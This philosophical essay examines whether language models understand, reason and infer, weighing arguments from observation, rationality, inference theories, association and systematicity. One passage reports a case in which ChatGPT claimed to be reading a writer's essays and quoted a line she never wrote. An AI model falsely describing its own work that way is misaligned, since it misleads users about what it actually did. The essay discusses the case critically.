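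The bolder version of "Needed, But Present" infers from Smith's guilt that he owned a gun, and the same reasoning can be used for language models. Cappelen and Dever say that Claude plainly answers questions. If a sceptic objects that answering questions requires understanding and that Claude understands nothing, they conclude that Claude does understand. The same starting point also works against requirements they reject. If Claude answers questions and has no body, then answering questions doesn't require a body. Whatever property the sceptic names, Claude either has it or doesn't need it, and someone certain that Claude answers questions can be sure of this before knowing which. Each requirement that Cappelen and Dever accept strengthens their case, because it adds another mental property that Claude must have.

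A reply that can defeat any objection, whatever its content, deserves some suspicion. As in the case against Smith, the reply is only as good as the evidence for its starting point. Cappelen and Dever admit that they are vastly more confident that ChatGPT understands questions than in any of their philosophical arguments. Their case therefore depends almost entirely on the evidence that ChatGPT understands questions.

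### The argument from observation

Cappelen and Dever think we can just look and see that ChatGPT understands questions. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we ask some Mandarin speakers to talk to her. Nobody begins with a theory of what a language is and then checks whether Nora satisfies it. They call that order of inquiry "the Reverse", and think it is almost always a bad way to proceed. For readers who want an argument anyway, they offer one that runs roughly as follows:

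1. People are excellent at detecting mental states, so when they judge that something believes or says things, their judgement is strong evidence that it does.
2. Many people have dealt with language models and judged in this way that the models believe and say things.
3. So there is a great deal of strong evidence that the models believe and say things.
4. We should believe what strong evidence supports, unless there is evidence against it.

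In support of the first premise, they observe that people almost never credit a refrigerator with a mind or take a neighbour to lack one. If pressed, they would put our accuracy at telling what has a mind well above 99 per cent. Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, ELIZA, is an awkward case for them, but they reply that it fooled people only briefly. In one transcript, a vice-president who doesn't know he is typing to ELIZA loses patience after four of its sentences and asks to talk in person. This isn't very good evidence that he detected a machine, since he could equally have thought that a person was being rude to him.

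A more serious problem is that the figure of 99 per cent comes from a world of people, pets and refrigerators. A birdwatcher who recognises robins by their song may be right 99 times in 100, until someone starts playing recordings in the wood. Developers train language models on human writing, and this would produce much of the behaviour that we take as a sign of mind whether or not there was a mind behind it. Bayes's rule shows how much this could matter:

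odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if there is a mind) / P(evidence if there is none).

Suppose that 99 per cent of things with minds converse well, and 1 per cent of things without minds do. The ratio is 99, so someone who starts with even odds that a thing has a mind should be 99 per cent sure once it converses well. Now suppose that training on human text would produce equally good conversation half the time without a mind. The ratio falls to about 2, and she should be only about two-thirds sure. The numbers are made up, but the evidence weakens whenever training makes good conversation more likely without a mind. Cappelen and Dever grant that mimicry is possible but say that a bare possibility is no reason for doubt. The sceptic has more than a bare possibility here, because she can point to the training. How far the ratio falls depends on the behaviour, since some things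 are much easier to imitate than others.

Observation can also go wrong in a long conversation. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. She gave it a link to an essay, and it called the piece "stunning". Later she asked whether it was actually reading her work. It replied that it was reading every word, and quoted a line that it said had stuck with it. She hadn't written that line, and ChatGPT hadn't retrieved the texts. Stone and Stojnić accept that ChatGPT's sentences had their ordinary meaning, since otherwise they couldn't have been false. But they argue that sentences can have meaning without a mind that intends it.

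Cappelen and Dever could answer that Guinzburg did find out, by asking more questions, and that a student who bluffs about a book he hasn't read still has a mind. Both points are fair. But the case suggests that a fluent reply is weak evidence for the particular mental act it describes, which here was reading. Their argument depends on particular acts, such as understanding a question, and not just on having a mind of some kind.

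### From answering questions to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever argue that if ChatGPT understands and answers questions, it has a mind much like ours. On their view, anything that reliably answers a variety of questions about a topic knows things about it, and whatever it knows, it also believes. Answering is an action, actions come from intentions, and intentions involve goals. Something that can choose answers that suit the questions and actions that suit its goals can reason. They don't claim that these links hold in every possible case. It is enough for their argument that an action is strong evidence of an intention, as smoke is of fire.

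An opponent they call the atomist accepts that the models answer questions but goes no further. In their example, Adam agrees that Claude has correctly answered his question about the capital of Spain, but denies that Claude knows what the capital is. They object that Adam can't explain why Claude keeps getting such questions right. He also can't easily find out what other people know, since their answers are among our main evidence for it. Adam has a better reply than they allow, because a pocket calculator is reliably right about products and square roots, and most people would say that it knows nothing. To keep their link between answers and knowledge, they have to deny that the calculator really answers questions, which means that reliably correct outputs aren't enough for answering. They could say that range and sensitivity to detail are also needed, since they contrast language models,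 which have both, with ELIZA, which was narrow and rigid, as a calculator is. But then the claim to knowledge rests on range and sensitivity, and Adam can fairly ask how much of each it takes.

The humanist accepts the links but holds that language models are too unlike us to have knowledge or plans. She may conclude that they don't understand questions after all, or that the links hold for people but don't hold in such an unusual case. Either way, she has to name a property that people have and models lack, and defend the claim that it matters.

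### Ascribing mental states by default

Grzankowski and colleagues start from similar observations but claim much less. They quote Stevan Harnad on a lifelong pen-pal. You would never have needed to see her to infer that she had a mind, so it would be arbitrary to deny that she had one on learning that she was a machine. By default, they ascribe mental states to anything that converses in this way, until someone gives a specific reason not to.

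The default applies only to undemanding states, which a system could have without a rich inner life. On an account like Jerry Fodor's, to believe that it is raining is to have an internal state that represents that it is raining and has the usual effects of such a belief. Together with a desire to stay dry, for instance, it leads to taking an umbrella. A language model might well have states of roughly this kind. Consciousness, rational deliberation, imaginative creativity and moral agency plausibly require much more, and Grzankowski and colleagues recommend caution about these.

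They acknowledge an obvious objection. Fodor's account may be wrong about human belief, and if so, it seems trivial to say that models have "beliefs" in his sense, as if the standard had been lowered to fit them. They reply that the account would still describe a real kind of mental state, simpler than human belief, which they call "F-belief". This won't persuade a deflationist, who will deny that F-belief is mental at all, but it gives her a specific claim to dispute.

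The default may not cover thinking, depending on what "thinking" means. On Chalmers's minimal notion, a thinker only needs to be able to judge that something is the case, and the default would plausibly cover that. If thinking means weighing reasons before reaching a decision, it is one of the demanding states, like rational deliberation, and good conversation isn't enough to show that a system does it.

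### The case for a strict definition

Researchers who measure machine reasoning need something firmer than a default. In *What is AI reasoning?*, Lawrence and Maasch (2026) complain that their field often claims that models reason without saying what reasoning is, so nobody can tell whether a test measures the right thing. They propose defining reasoning before measuring it, the order that Cappelen and Dever call the Reverse. Both approaches have their uses. A biologist can recognise frogs without a theory of frogs, but she has to decide what to count before she can report that their number has risen by ten per cent.

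An earlier and longer version of the argument, *Position* (2025), warns of "reasoning zombies", systems that talk like reasoners but have no valid process of reasoning inside. It defines reasoning as the exact application of rules. At step *t* the reasoner is in a state Sₜ = ⟨Bₜ, Eₜ, Rₜ⟩, which consists of its current beliefs, evidence and rules. New evidence may arrive, and the reasoner applies one of its rules, *r*, to reach new beliefs:

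Bₜ₊₁ = r(Bₜ, Eₜ₊₁).

A reasoning step is valid if and only if it comes from applying one of the reasoner's rules to its present state. The reasoner must apply the rule exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes", but it may pick its rules at random, and its conclusion may be false. Some rules can change other rules, so a system may learn its rules from data instead of getting them from a programmer.

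As a definition of thinking, this would be extremely liberal. A thermostat could meet it if we count the last temperature it recorded as its belief, the new reading as its evidence and its switching rule as its rule, and so could the lookup-table machine. Lawrence and Maasch themselves point out that a program that answers "4" to every question meets the definition. So does a simple word predictor that counts which word most often followed the previous one in some text. They say that meeting the definition isn't necessarily meaningful in itself, and that researchers must spell out the rules and beliefs for the task at hand. A language model always follows the arithmetic of its own network, but we want to know whether it follows the rules of logic when given a logic problem.

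Once we specify the rules in this way, the definition risks being chauvinist. A student who knows how to carry digits but forgets to in one sum out of twenty isn't applying the rule exactly, yet she is surely reasoning. Lawrence and Maasch avoid the problem by making no claims about natural minds. That is reasonable if their definition is a specification for machines, as much of their case suggests. They argue that in medicine or policing, people need a guarantee that the process is valid, because a system with good test scores may still fail in rare or unfamiliar situations. Elsewhere they accept that a reasoning zombie may be good enough. But if the definition is an account of what reasoning is, we can't excuse the student's slip and hold the same slip against a machine.

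Researchers who agree that they need a definition of reasoning may still choose different ones. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats reasoning as a form of search, and appeals to John Locke, who wrote that when the mind can't compare two ideas directly, it has to find other ideas that connect them. Lawrence and Maasch object that a system can reason by following a fixed procedure, with nothing to search for. They quote Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who said that a theorem-proving program searches, because it is looking for a path to the theorem, and also reasons, because each new statement follows logically from earlier ones. In a survey they cite, 44.7 per cent of respondents agreed that reasoning involves a search process. Either definition makes claims about machine reasoning testable. But a model could meet only one of them, and some of the disagreement about whether it reasons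 would then be about what the word means.

### Moving goalposts

Without a fixed definition, people can also change the standard after they have seen the results. Computers were once people who did calculations by hand, which plainly took thought, but few people now say that a calculator thinks. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, quotes a joke by the computer scientist Larry Tesler that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. In the same book, Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue had won a game against the world champion Garry Kasparov, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

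A change of mind like Hofstadter's needn't be unfair to machines. Good chess had been evidence of thought because thinking was the only known way to play it well. Deep Blue played well by examining enormous numbers of positions every second, so good chess became weaker evidence. It would be unfair to treat a task as weaker evidence merely because a machine had managed it, without finding out how.

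Standards for thought can also be loosened in the machines' favour. Lawrence and Maasch complain that researchers often treat high scores on "reasoning tasks" as reasoning. Such tasks are problems that an average person would have to reason about if she had never seen them before. A person who solves one has therefore probably reasoned, but we can't infer the same about a model trained on similar problems.

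## Rationality and inference: whether a thinker must draw conclusions for reasons

People sometimes reach the right answer for a bad reason, so good answers alone don't show that someone reasons well. Stoljar and Zhang argue that if ChatGPT thought, its conclusions would rest on bad reasons, however good its answers were. They also hold that thinkers are by nature rational, so they conclude that ChatGPT doesn't think.

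### The argument from rationality

Gottlieb and colleagues state the argument for language models in general:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

Both premises can be true if the models don't think, even though they seem to contradict each other. A detective might reason the same way. If the gardener was the thief, he came through the locked door, because there is no other way in. But he can't have come through it, because he had no key. So the gardener wasn't the thief.

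Stoljar and Zhang count a thinker as rational if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct if its starting beliefs entail the conclusion or confirm it, which usually means making it more probable.

In support of premise 1, Stoljar and Zhang imagine a supposed thinker who never responds correctly to evidence. Suppose a man sees rain on the window and comes to believe that seven is an even number, then hears the doorbell and comes to believe that Peru has won a war. If he always formed beliefs this way, they say, it would be better to assume that he isn't a thinker than that he is such an irrational one. They intend premise 1 to hold only by and large, so it is compatible with the many mistakes that psychologists such as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman have found in human judgement.

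This example suggests only that a thinker must get something right, whereas premise 1 requires it to get most things right. A gambler whose inferences are correct four times in ten isn't rational by the definition, but she is obviously thinking. Stoljar and Zhang could weaken premise 1 to say that thinkers sometimes infer correctly, but they would then have to strengthen premise 2 to say that language models, if they thought, would never infer correctly.

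Their support for premise 2 might supply this. On their view, a model's evidence consists of statistical patterns among tokens. Suppose it believes that "France" usually follows "Paris is in", and concludes that Paris is in France. It has drawn a conclusion about a city from evidence about words, a confusion philosophers call a use-mention error. An extreme case would be arguing that Paris must be a small city because "Paris" has only five letters. If all of a model's beliefs about the world came from beliefs about tokens, it would make such errors all the time.

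But facts about words can be good evidence about the world. Someone who has never been to Europe but reads in a hundred books that Paris is in France has excellent evidence that it is, because people seldom write such things unless they are true. The frequency of a sentence often has a lot to do with its truth, unlike the length of a city's name, which has nothing to do with the city's size. Millière and Buckner make the related point that the training text arguably links models to the world indirectly, because people's dealings with the world shaped what they wrote. Stoljar and Zhang could answer that the reader knows the books describe a world, while a model has only the patterns. But their definition of a correct inference doesn't require a thinker to know why her evidence is good. If they added this requirement, many of our own inferences would not count as correct, since few people could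 say why they trust what they read.

A model might also draw conclusions about words alone, for example that "France" will come next. Stoljar and Zhang grant that such inferences could be correct, but they give this little weight because the models would be right only about tokens. The concession weakens their argument more than they acknowledge. A scholar who works out which sign will probably come next in an undeciphered script is thinking, even though she doesn't know what the signs mean. If a model did the same and was usually right, it would be rational by the definition, and premise 2 would be false. The argument could then show at most that models don't think about the world.

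The conclusions that models draw from descriptions of situations are also relevant to premise 2. *Language and Thought* (2025) reports that language models regularly draw reasonably good conclusions across a wide range of subjects, and that no other AI systems do. Stoljar and Zhang can accept this, since a good conclusion may rest on bad grounds. But they then have to explain why steps that don't support their conclusions so often lead to conclusions that follow from the description. The obvious explanation is that patterns in human writing carry information about what follows from what. If so, those patterns can also support conclusions about the world.

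Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that any system that works by predicting the next word will give incoherent probabilities when asked for forecasts. Suppose it puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60 per cent and the chance of no rain at 60 per cent too. A bookmaker could sell it two bets for 60p each, one paying £1 if it rains and the other paying £1 if it doesn't. The system would pay £1.20 and get back only £1, whatever the weather. This counts against calling the models perfectly rational, but people's probabilities are often incoherent too, and nobody takes that to show that people don't think.

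### Bad inferences are still inferences

Gottlieb and colleagues reject premise 1. They argue that irrationality, far from ruling out thought, requires it:

1. If a subject is irrational during some period, it makes incorrect inferences during that period.
2. If it makes incorrect inferences, it makes inferences.
3. If it makes inferences, it thinks.
4. So if a subject is irrational during some period, it thinks during that period.

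Stoljar and Zhang accept steps 1 and 3, so the dispute is about step 2. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that an incorrect inference is still an inference, unlike counterfeit money, which isn't money. A mathematics teacher who finds a bad inference in a pupil's work doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. Similarly, they say, someone who sees a straight stick that looks bent gets its shape wrong but still sees it.

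The argument seems sound, but it doesn't fully answer the case of the man who never responds correctly to evidence, because it applies only to a subject that we already know to be irrational. We don't call a stone irrational, because it makes no inferences at all. Stoljar and Zhang claim that we should describe a system that never gets anything right as we describe the stone. The teacher can recognise one bad inference because the rest of the page shows that the pupil is trying to follow the rules. If every answer on every page had nothing to do with its question, she would suspect that the pupil was writing down numbers at random. Telling her that bad inferences are still inferences wouldn't help, because she would be wondering whether the pupil was making any inferences at all.

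A critic could try to describe a mind that plainly infers and is always wrong. Gottlieb and colleagues mention a mind with a bad rule built into it, such as the fallacy of affirming the consequent: if it rained, the ground is wet; the ground is wet; so it rained. But the premises of this fallacy often confirm its conclusion. If rain always wets the ground, then by Bayes's rule

P(rain | wet) = P(rain) / P(wet),

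which is greater than P(rain) whenever rain is possible and the ground isn't certain to be wet. If it rains on 30 per cent of nights and the ground is wet on 40 per cent of mornings, wet ground raises the probability of rain from 30 to 75 per cent. By Stoljar and Zhang's definition, a mind with this rule would often infer correctly.

Suppose a mind always drew the wrong conclusion. From "if it rained, the ground is wet" and "it rained", it would infer "the ground is not wet", and it would do the same with every other subject. We would then have to ask why we translated one of its symbols as "not", because leaving that word out would make all these inferences correct. Donald Davidson used considerations like this to argue that we can't make sense of a creature's beliefs unless we find it largely rational. A man with a high fever might draw only absurd conclusions for an hour and still be thinking,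 but we recognise them as conclusions partly because we know how he reasons when he is well.

So Stoljar and Zhang have a reasonable case that a system that never infers correctly doesn't think. To apply it to language models, they must show that the models never infer correctly, which depends on the doubtful claim that evidence about words can't support conclusions about the world.

### Three accounts of inference

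Gottlieb and colleagues also defend step 2 by arguing that three theories of inference all allow for bad inferences. The theories differ greatly in what they require of a thinker.

The strictest account of inference comes from Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*. In his example, someone wakes up, remembers that it rained last night and, knowing that rain makes the streets wet, concludes that they are wet. She does this consciously, though with little effort. According to Boghossian's taking condition, she infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. If her only reason for believing that the streets are wet is that a neighbour told her, she hasn't inferred it from the rain, even if she notices that rain would explain it. The condition helps to explain why we hold people responsible for poor reasoning, because it treats drawing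 a conclusion as something a person does rather than something that merely happens to them, like a hiccup.

"Taking" is hard to define. Suppose it is a further belief that the rain supports the conclusion about the streets. The woman must then get from this belief and her other premises to her conclusion. That step looks like another inference, which would need another taking. Lewis Carroll made a similar difficulty famous in an 1895 story in which a tortoise refuses to accept a conclusion until Achilles adds another premise, and then another. Boghossian denies that taking has to involve thoughts about one's own thoughts. In later work, he distinguishes several grades of inference and admits that quick cases like the rain example don't seem to involve an explicit state of taking, although an adult could easily form one. He puts children's inferences a grade lower, using the example of a boy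 who sees his friend's bicycle during hide-and-seek.

Other philosophers replace the taking condition or drop it. *Metacognition of inferential transitions* proposes replacing it with a feeling that the conclusion follows, which doesn't require any belief about the premises. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference, and that we can understand inference without it.

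If taking is a belief about what supports what, infants and most animals probably don't infer. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, suggests an unreflective kind of taking that human and non-human animals could share. Language models are harder to classify because they readily write that their premises support their conclusions, but writing this doesn't show that they drew the conclusions for that reason, as the condition requires. Millière and Buckner consider the case for reasoning in language models tenuous on accounts this demanding, partly because it is controversial whether the models have beliefs. Floridi and colleagues firmly deny that they do, and so hold that models infer only by analogy. On their view, statistical patterns in text reflect human reasoning, so we can read a model's output as if it were reasoning.

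Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defend a less demanding account, on which a thinker can infer unconsciously and without taking anything to support anything. They require mental states with parts arranged somewhat like the words of a sentence, and a rule that leads from one state to the next because of that arrangement. Consider the rule

F(x); if F(x), then G(x); therefore G(x).

The step works the same way whatever F and G stand for, whether chairs or couches, and nothing else may intervene to cause it. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, a rule built into a mind must describe how the mind would move if it made no mistakes, even if it makes so many that its actual moves rarely fit the rule. A mind could also fit the rule regularly without having it built in. So we can't tell whether a system infers just by counting its correct answers.

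Philosophers disagree about whether this account allows bad rules of inference. Gottlieb and colleagues say that a fallacy could be one of the built-in rules, since the rules only need to be formal. Millière and Buckner describe the account as requiring logical rules that aim to preserve truth, which would exclude fallacies. Even on their reading, a mind that can make good inferences could also make bad ones by misapplying a good rule.

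On this account, an infant or a lion infers only if it has sentence-like mental states. It may have them without speaking a language, and Gottlieb and colleagues cite evidence that human and animal minds use such states even in perception. They also cite studies that found little sign of the required structure in language models. Millière and Buckner cite later experiments in which small transformers learned circuits that follow rules regardless of content.

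Buckner's 2019 account is the most permissive of the three. He starts from animals, including a group of lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions usually leave giraffes alone because a giraffe's kick can kill them, but these lions have learned to attack giraffes in sandy river beds, where the giraffes can get stuck. A lioness who sees a giraffe on sand judges that the situation resembles earlier ones in which hunting went well, and acts on that judgement. She applies no formal rule and needs no sentence-like thoughts. Buckner regards this kind of inference as a refined form of association, with no sharp line between the two. Gottlieb and colleagues add that she can infer badly. If a storm has left slightly too little sand to trap the giraffe's legs and she can't see the difference, she will make the same judgement and be kicked in the head.

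Animals and infants can infer in Buckner's sense, and language models might too. Millière and Buckner say that a model would need general procedures that respond to structure in its internal vectors, rather than memorised pairs of input and output. A memorised pair is enough to complete "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". Buckner's account may be too broad, because a spam filter also sorts messages by their similarity to earlier ones, and few people would say that it infers anything. Buckner can reply that the lioness interprets the same sight differently in different places. A simple filter can't do this, but a sophisticated one might.

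Research on animals makes the strict accounts harder to defend as accounts of all inference. In *Rethinking Inference*, Newen and Sreckovic point out that several species succeed at reasoning tasks without words, and they deny that inference needs language or explicit rules. They propose comparing inferences along several dimensions. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) similarly describes a continuum from merely causal transitions to conscious inferences that people put into words. On such a view, we could place each kind of transition in a language model somewhere between the extremes, and there might be no general answer to whether the models infer.

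### The claim that models think only by association

Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that language models make no inferences, good or bad. They leave open whether the models think, but believe that if the models do, it is probably only by association.

In an associative transition, one mental state brings about another through a stored link, without applying a rule. For example, the thought of Paris may bring up the thought of France. The link can be stronger in one direction than the other, as mangoes make people think of fruit more often than fruit makes them think of mangoes. Linking two ideas also doesn't amount to asserting anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* explains that someone in whom the idea of birds reliably brings up the idea of flying has not thereby thought that birds fly.

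We count associative transitions between ideas as thinking in people. Someone who hears the word "unscrupulous" may say that it made her think of lawyers. If association is enough for thinking, premise 1 of the argument from rationality is false, because a creature that only associated ideas would think without making inferences, and so without being rational. This answers Stoljar and Zhang better than the argument that bad inferences are still inferences, since it doesn't depend on finding any inferences in the system. They might reply that association counts as thinking in us only because we also reason with the thoughts it brings up. Gottlieb and colleagues assume, without argument, that the models' internal states are thoughts about the world, and a sceptic can refuse to accept this.

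A neural network consists of weighted links, but Gottlieb and colleagues argue that this doesn't show that a language model only makes associations. Many researchers believe that the brain is also a network of weighted links and that it still makes logical inferences. The dispute is about how one thought leads to another, and the material that carries the thoughts doesn't settle that.

Gottlieb and colleagues test whether a transition is associative by looking at what can change it. They take this test from Mandelbaum (2014), who argued in *Attitude, Inference, Association* that if implicit biases are associations, rational argument shouldn't shift them. Associations are hard to change by giving someone reasons. A man who gets violently sick after eating lutefisk, a Norwegian dish of dried fish, will find the smell disgusting from then on, even if he learns that somebody had poisoned that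 plate. Likewise, salt will go on reminding people of pepper even if someone offers them $50,000 to stop making the connection.

Psychologists have traditionally recognised two ways to weaken an association. In extinction, the two things stop occurring together. A dog that salivates at a bell gradually stops if the bell keeps ringing and no food arrives. In counterconditioning, something that used to go with a good experience now goes with a bad one, or the reverse. Beliefs that rest on reasons can change much faster. In one experiment, people read about a man who broke into a building and seemed to ransack it. When they learned that he was rescuing people from a fire, their opinion of him improved immediately, even on tests of their automatic reactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions such results as evidence that even automatic attitudes aren't mere associations.

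Gottlieb and colleagues' argument about language models is then:

1. If extinction and counterconditioning can directly change a transition and reasons can't, the transition is probably associative.
2. Extinction and counterconditioning can directly change the transitions in language models, and reasons can't.
3. So the transitions in language models are probably associative.

### Training and settings

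Gottlieb and colleagues support premise 2 by considering four ways of changing what a model does: more pretraining, fine-tuning, new settings and conversation.

Gottlieb and colleagues illustrate more pretraining with a toy model trained only on "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense. The model always produces "furiously" after "sleep". Its developers then train it on all of Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", and eventually it produces "peacefully" instead. Gottlieb and colleagues call this extinction because "sleep" repeatedly appears in the new training text without "furiously".

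Gottlieb and colleagues regard fine-tuning as counterconditioning. A model that has read many internet forums may answer a user with "that's a stupid question". People give such replies low scores, and after enough training the insults stop. The low score discourages the behaviour that led to it, as an unpleasant experience does in an animal. Gottlieb and colleagues stress that this comparison is about the score's effect and doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

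Both descriptions are plausible for these examples, but they don't show that the transitions are associative, because this kind of training could also change a system that follows rules. A pupil who always forgets to carry digits may improve because her teacher keeps marking her sums wrong, yet she is learning a procedure she can apply to new numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says more generally that associative learning can produce states that aren't associations. Premise 1 applies only to transitions that reasons can't change, so even if extinction and counterconditioning change these transitions, we still need to know whether reasons can change them too.

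A model's settings are a different matter. The best known is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of the next token is. If the network gives token *i* the score zᵢ, the probability of choosing it at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose only two tokens are possible and one scores 2 points more than the other. At a temperature of 1, the system picks the higher-scoring token about 88 per cent of the time, and at a temperature of 2, about 73 per cent. As the temperature approaches 0, it picks that token every time. A model that always answers "France" when someone asks where Paris is may give more varied replies at a higher temperature.

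Gottlieb and colleagues argue that changing the temperature doesn't directly change any transition. They compare it to electrodes that make you think of food whenever you try to solve an equation. The electrodes would disturb your thoughts whether or not you had been reasoning, so the disturbance isn't evidence either way. This seems right, and the formula also supports it, since the temperature affects only the choice among tokens the network has already scored, not how the network calculates those scores.

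### Learning from a conversation

Conversation is the hardest case for Gottlieb and colleagues, because users seem to give models reasons, and the models seem to respond to them. If a model says that Baltimore is the capital of Texas and the user points out that Baltimore isn't in Texas, the model will usually correct itself. Models can also pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Gottlieb and colleagues describe a prompt that gives y as 3, 5 and 7 when x is 1, 2 and 3, and asks for y when x is 4. In the first two pairs, y rises by 2 when x rises by 1, and y is 3 when x is 1, so one can infer that y = 2x + 1. This rule also fits the third pair, and it gives 9 when x is 4. A model will answer 9, and Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this doesn't look much like associative learning.

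The example is weaker than it could be, because 3, 5, 7, 9 is also the sequence of odd numbers, which must appear many times in a model's training data. The model could answer 9 without using x. A better prompt would pair 3 with 47, 8 with 132 and 20 with 336, and ask for the number that goes with 11. The rule is y = 17x − 4, so the answer is 183, which no familiar sequence suggests. Another good test is to tell a model that Zorvin wronged Plessa, ask who deserves an apology, and then swap the names. Both versions contain the same words and would bring up the same ideas, but the right answer changes. Nobody has used these names before, so the model can't have learned to link either of them with deserving an apology, and has to respond to who wronged whom.

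Gottlieb and colleagues' main reply is that a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, and they argue from this that nothing a user says can become the model's own reason. They distinguish a reason that merely counts in favour of an action from one that actually moves someone to act. Health is a reason to eat vegetables, but a child may eat them only to please her parents. The rest of the argument runs as follows:

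1. To change a model's transitions rationally, something in the conversation must become a reason that moves the model.
2. Nothing can move a thinker as a reason unless the thinker believes it.
3. A language model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, so it can't acquire one unless its weights change.
4. The weights don't change during a conversation.
5. So a conversation can't change a model's transitions rationally.

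Some philosophers say the reasons that move people are beliefs, and others say they are the propositions or facts that people believe. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that step 2 holds either way, since the rain can't be a woman's reason for taking an umbrella if she has no idea that it is raining.

Step 3 is the weak point. A running model has not only its weights but also stored results for earlier tokens. These results can carry the information that Baltimore isn't in Texas, and they affect what the model writes next. Such a state might be a belief, or play the same role as one, for as long as the conversation lasts. Gottlieb and colleagues say that beliefs are plausibly located in the weights because they are standing states. But they also count passing judgements as thoughts, and a passing judgement can move someone to act. A driver who sees a child run into the road brakes because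 of what she has just judged, whether or not she will remember it tomorrow.

A patient with severe amnesia is a closer comparison. If a nurse tells him that it is raining, he may ask for an umbrella, although he will forget the remark within minutes. He clearly asks because of the rain, so acting on a reason does not require lasting storage. Gottlieb and colleagues could say that he briefly believes it is raining, and that something in his brain has changed. But then a brief change is enough for belief, and they need to explain why a change in a model's stored results is not. If they reply that this changes only the instance and not the network, their argument does not settle whether the instance can respond to reasons.

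We should also expect fixed weights if a model did reason by rules. When someone applies a rule of logic to new premises, the rule stays the same, and a theorem-proving program runs the same code on every problem. A model's weights might hold general procedures, and its temporary state might hold the particular facts it applies them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes artificial systems that learn in a similar way. Slow training on many related tasks adjusts a network's weights until it can adapt quickly to a new task of the same kind, much as people who have solved many puzzles of one type get faster at new ones. So gradual training by rewards and repetition can produce a system that learns quickly.

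A defender of the associative view might deny that the conversation changes any transition, and say that the question about Texas is one stimulus, the question plus the correction is another, and training has linked each to a different response. But the same could be said of people. When the readers learned about the fire and changed their opinion of the man in the building, they too were responding to a new stimulus, the old story plus the new information. If every such change can be redescribed this way, the test can't distinguish reasoning from association in anyone.

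Gottlieb and colleagues also consider whether a conversation might work rationally by directing a model's attention, without giving it beliefs. Susanna Siegel argues that attention is open to rational criticism, but only when the conclusion of an inference controls it. For example, an employer attends irrationally if he skips parts of a job application because of something he inferred from a prejudice. To apply this to a model, we would already need to know whether it infers, so Gottlieb and colleagues are right that attention doesn't provide independent evidence. But the same circularity limits their own conclusion, because they admit that conversation may be rational if the models can infer, and they give no separate reason to think they can't.

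They have a better objection to anyone who concludes that a model makes inferences just because it has certain abilities. Some of a person's abilities depend on inferences that the person doesn't make. For example, the light reaching your eyes could come from a small object nearby or a large one far away, and your visual system has to work out which. Psychologists often call this inference, but you don't infer anything yourself; you just see the object. Similarly, part of a language model might work out that y = 17x − 4 without the model as a whole inferring it.

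With vision, we can tell the difference partly because the result doesn't respond to what the person knows. In a well-known illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions seem to differ in length, even after you have measured them. A model's answer to the number puzzle can change with new information. If the user of the simpler prompt adds that she printed the two columns the wrong way round, the right answer for 4 changes from 9 to 1.5, and a capable model can revise its answer and explain the change. This makes it harder to treat the calculation as a process beneath the level of the model. But it doesn't show that the model follows a rule, since many different internal processes could produce the same revision.

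## Internal representations, rules and world models

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that only operations on internal representations made of parts, as sentences are made of words, could explain thinking. A model's behaviour alone may not show whether it has such representations. But researchers with access to a model can record and change the numbers inside it, so they can test this requirement more directly than most other proposed requirements for thinking.

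### Systematicity and the language of thought

Someone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this the systematicity of thought. By contrast, a tourist who has memorised "The dog bit the man" from a phrasebook may not be able to say "The man bit the dog". Thought is also productive, meaning that a limited stock of concepts is enough for an unlimited number of new thoughts. According to Millière and Buckner, the classic explanation of both features is that the meaning of a complex expression comes from its parts and how they combine. Fodor held that thoughts have this structure too. Philosophers call such an inner system a language of thought, though it need not resemble any spoken language.

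In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn used systematicity to pose a dilemma for neural networks:

1. Thought is systematic because mental representations have parts, and mental processes respond to how those parts are arranged.
2. If a neural network has no such representations, it can't explain why thought is systematic.
3. If it does have them, it is only another way of building a symbolic machine.

They were arguing against the idea that neural networks offer a new theory of the human mind. Step 3 doesn't count against the separate claim that language models think, because a network that implements a symbolic machine has the structured representations that thinking supposedly requires.

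Systematicity also doesn't establish step 1 if "parts" means something like words in a sentence. If a map shows the café north of the church, swapping the two symbols makes it show the church north of the café. A mind that used maps would therefore be systematic about places without having anything like sentences. So although systematicity is good evidence for parts that can be rearranged, it is weaker evidence for a language of thought.

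Researchers test whether transformers generalise systematically by training them on artificial data that leaves out certain combinations. For example, a word may appear only as a subject in training but as an object in the test. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers do almost perfectly when they only have to fit known words into familiar structures, but fail almost completely when the structure is new, such as phrases nested more deeply than any in training. Later work traced some of these failures to quirks of the tests, and results improved significantly once researchers removed those quirks. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many small, randomly generated languages, each with its own rules. It then followed instructions in new languages as accurately as people did, and made similar mistakes. Critics found that it still failed on trivial variations, such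 as more repetitions than there were in its training data.

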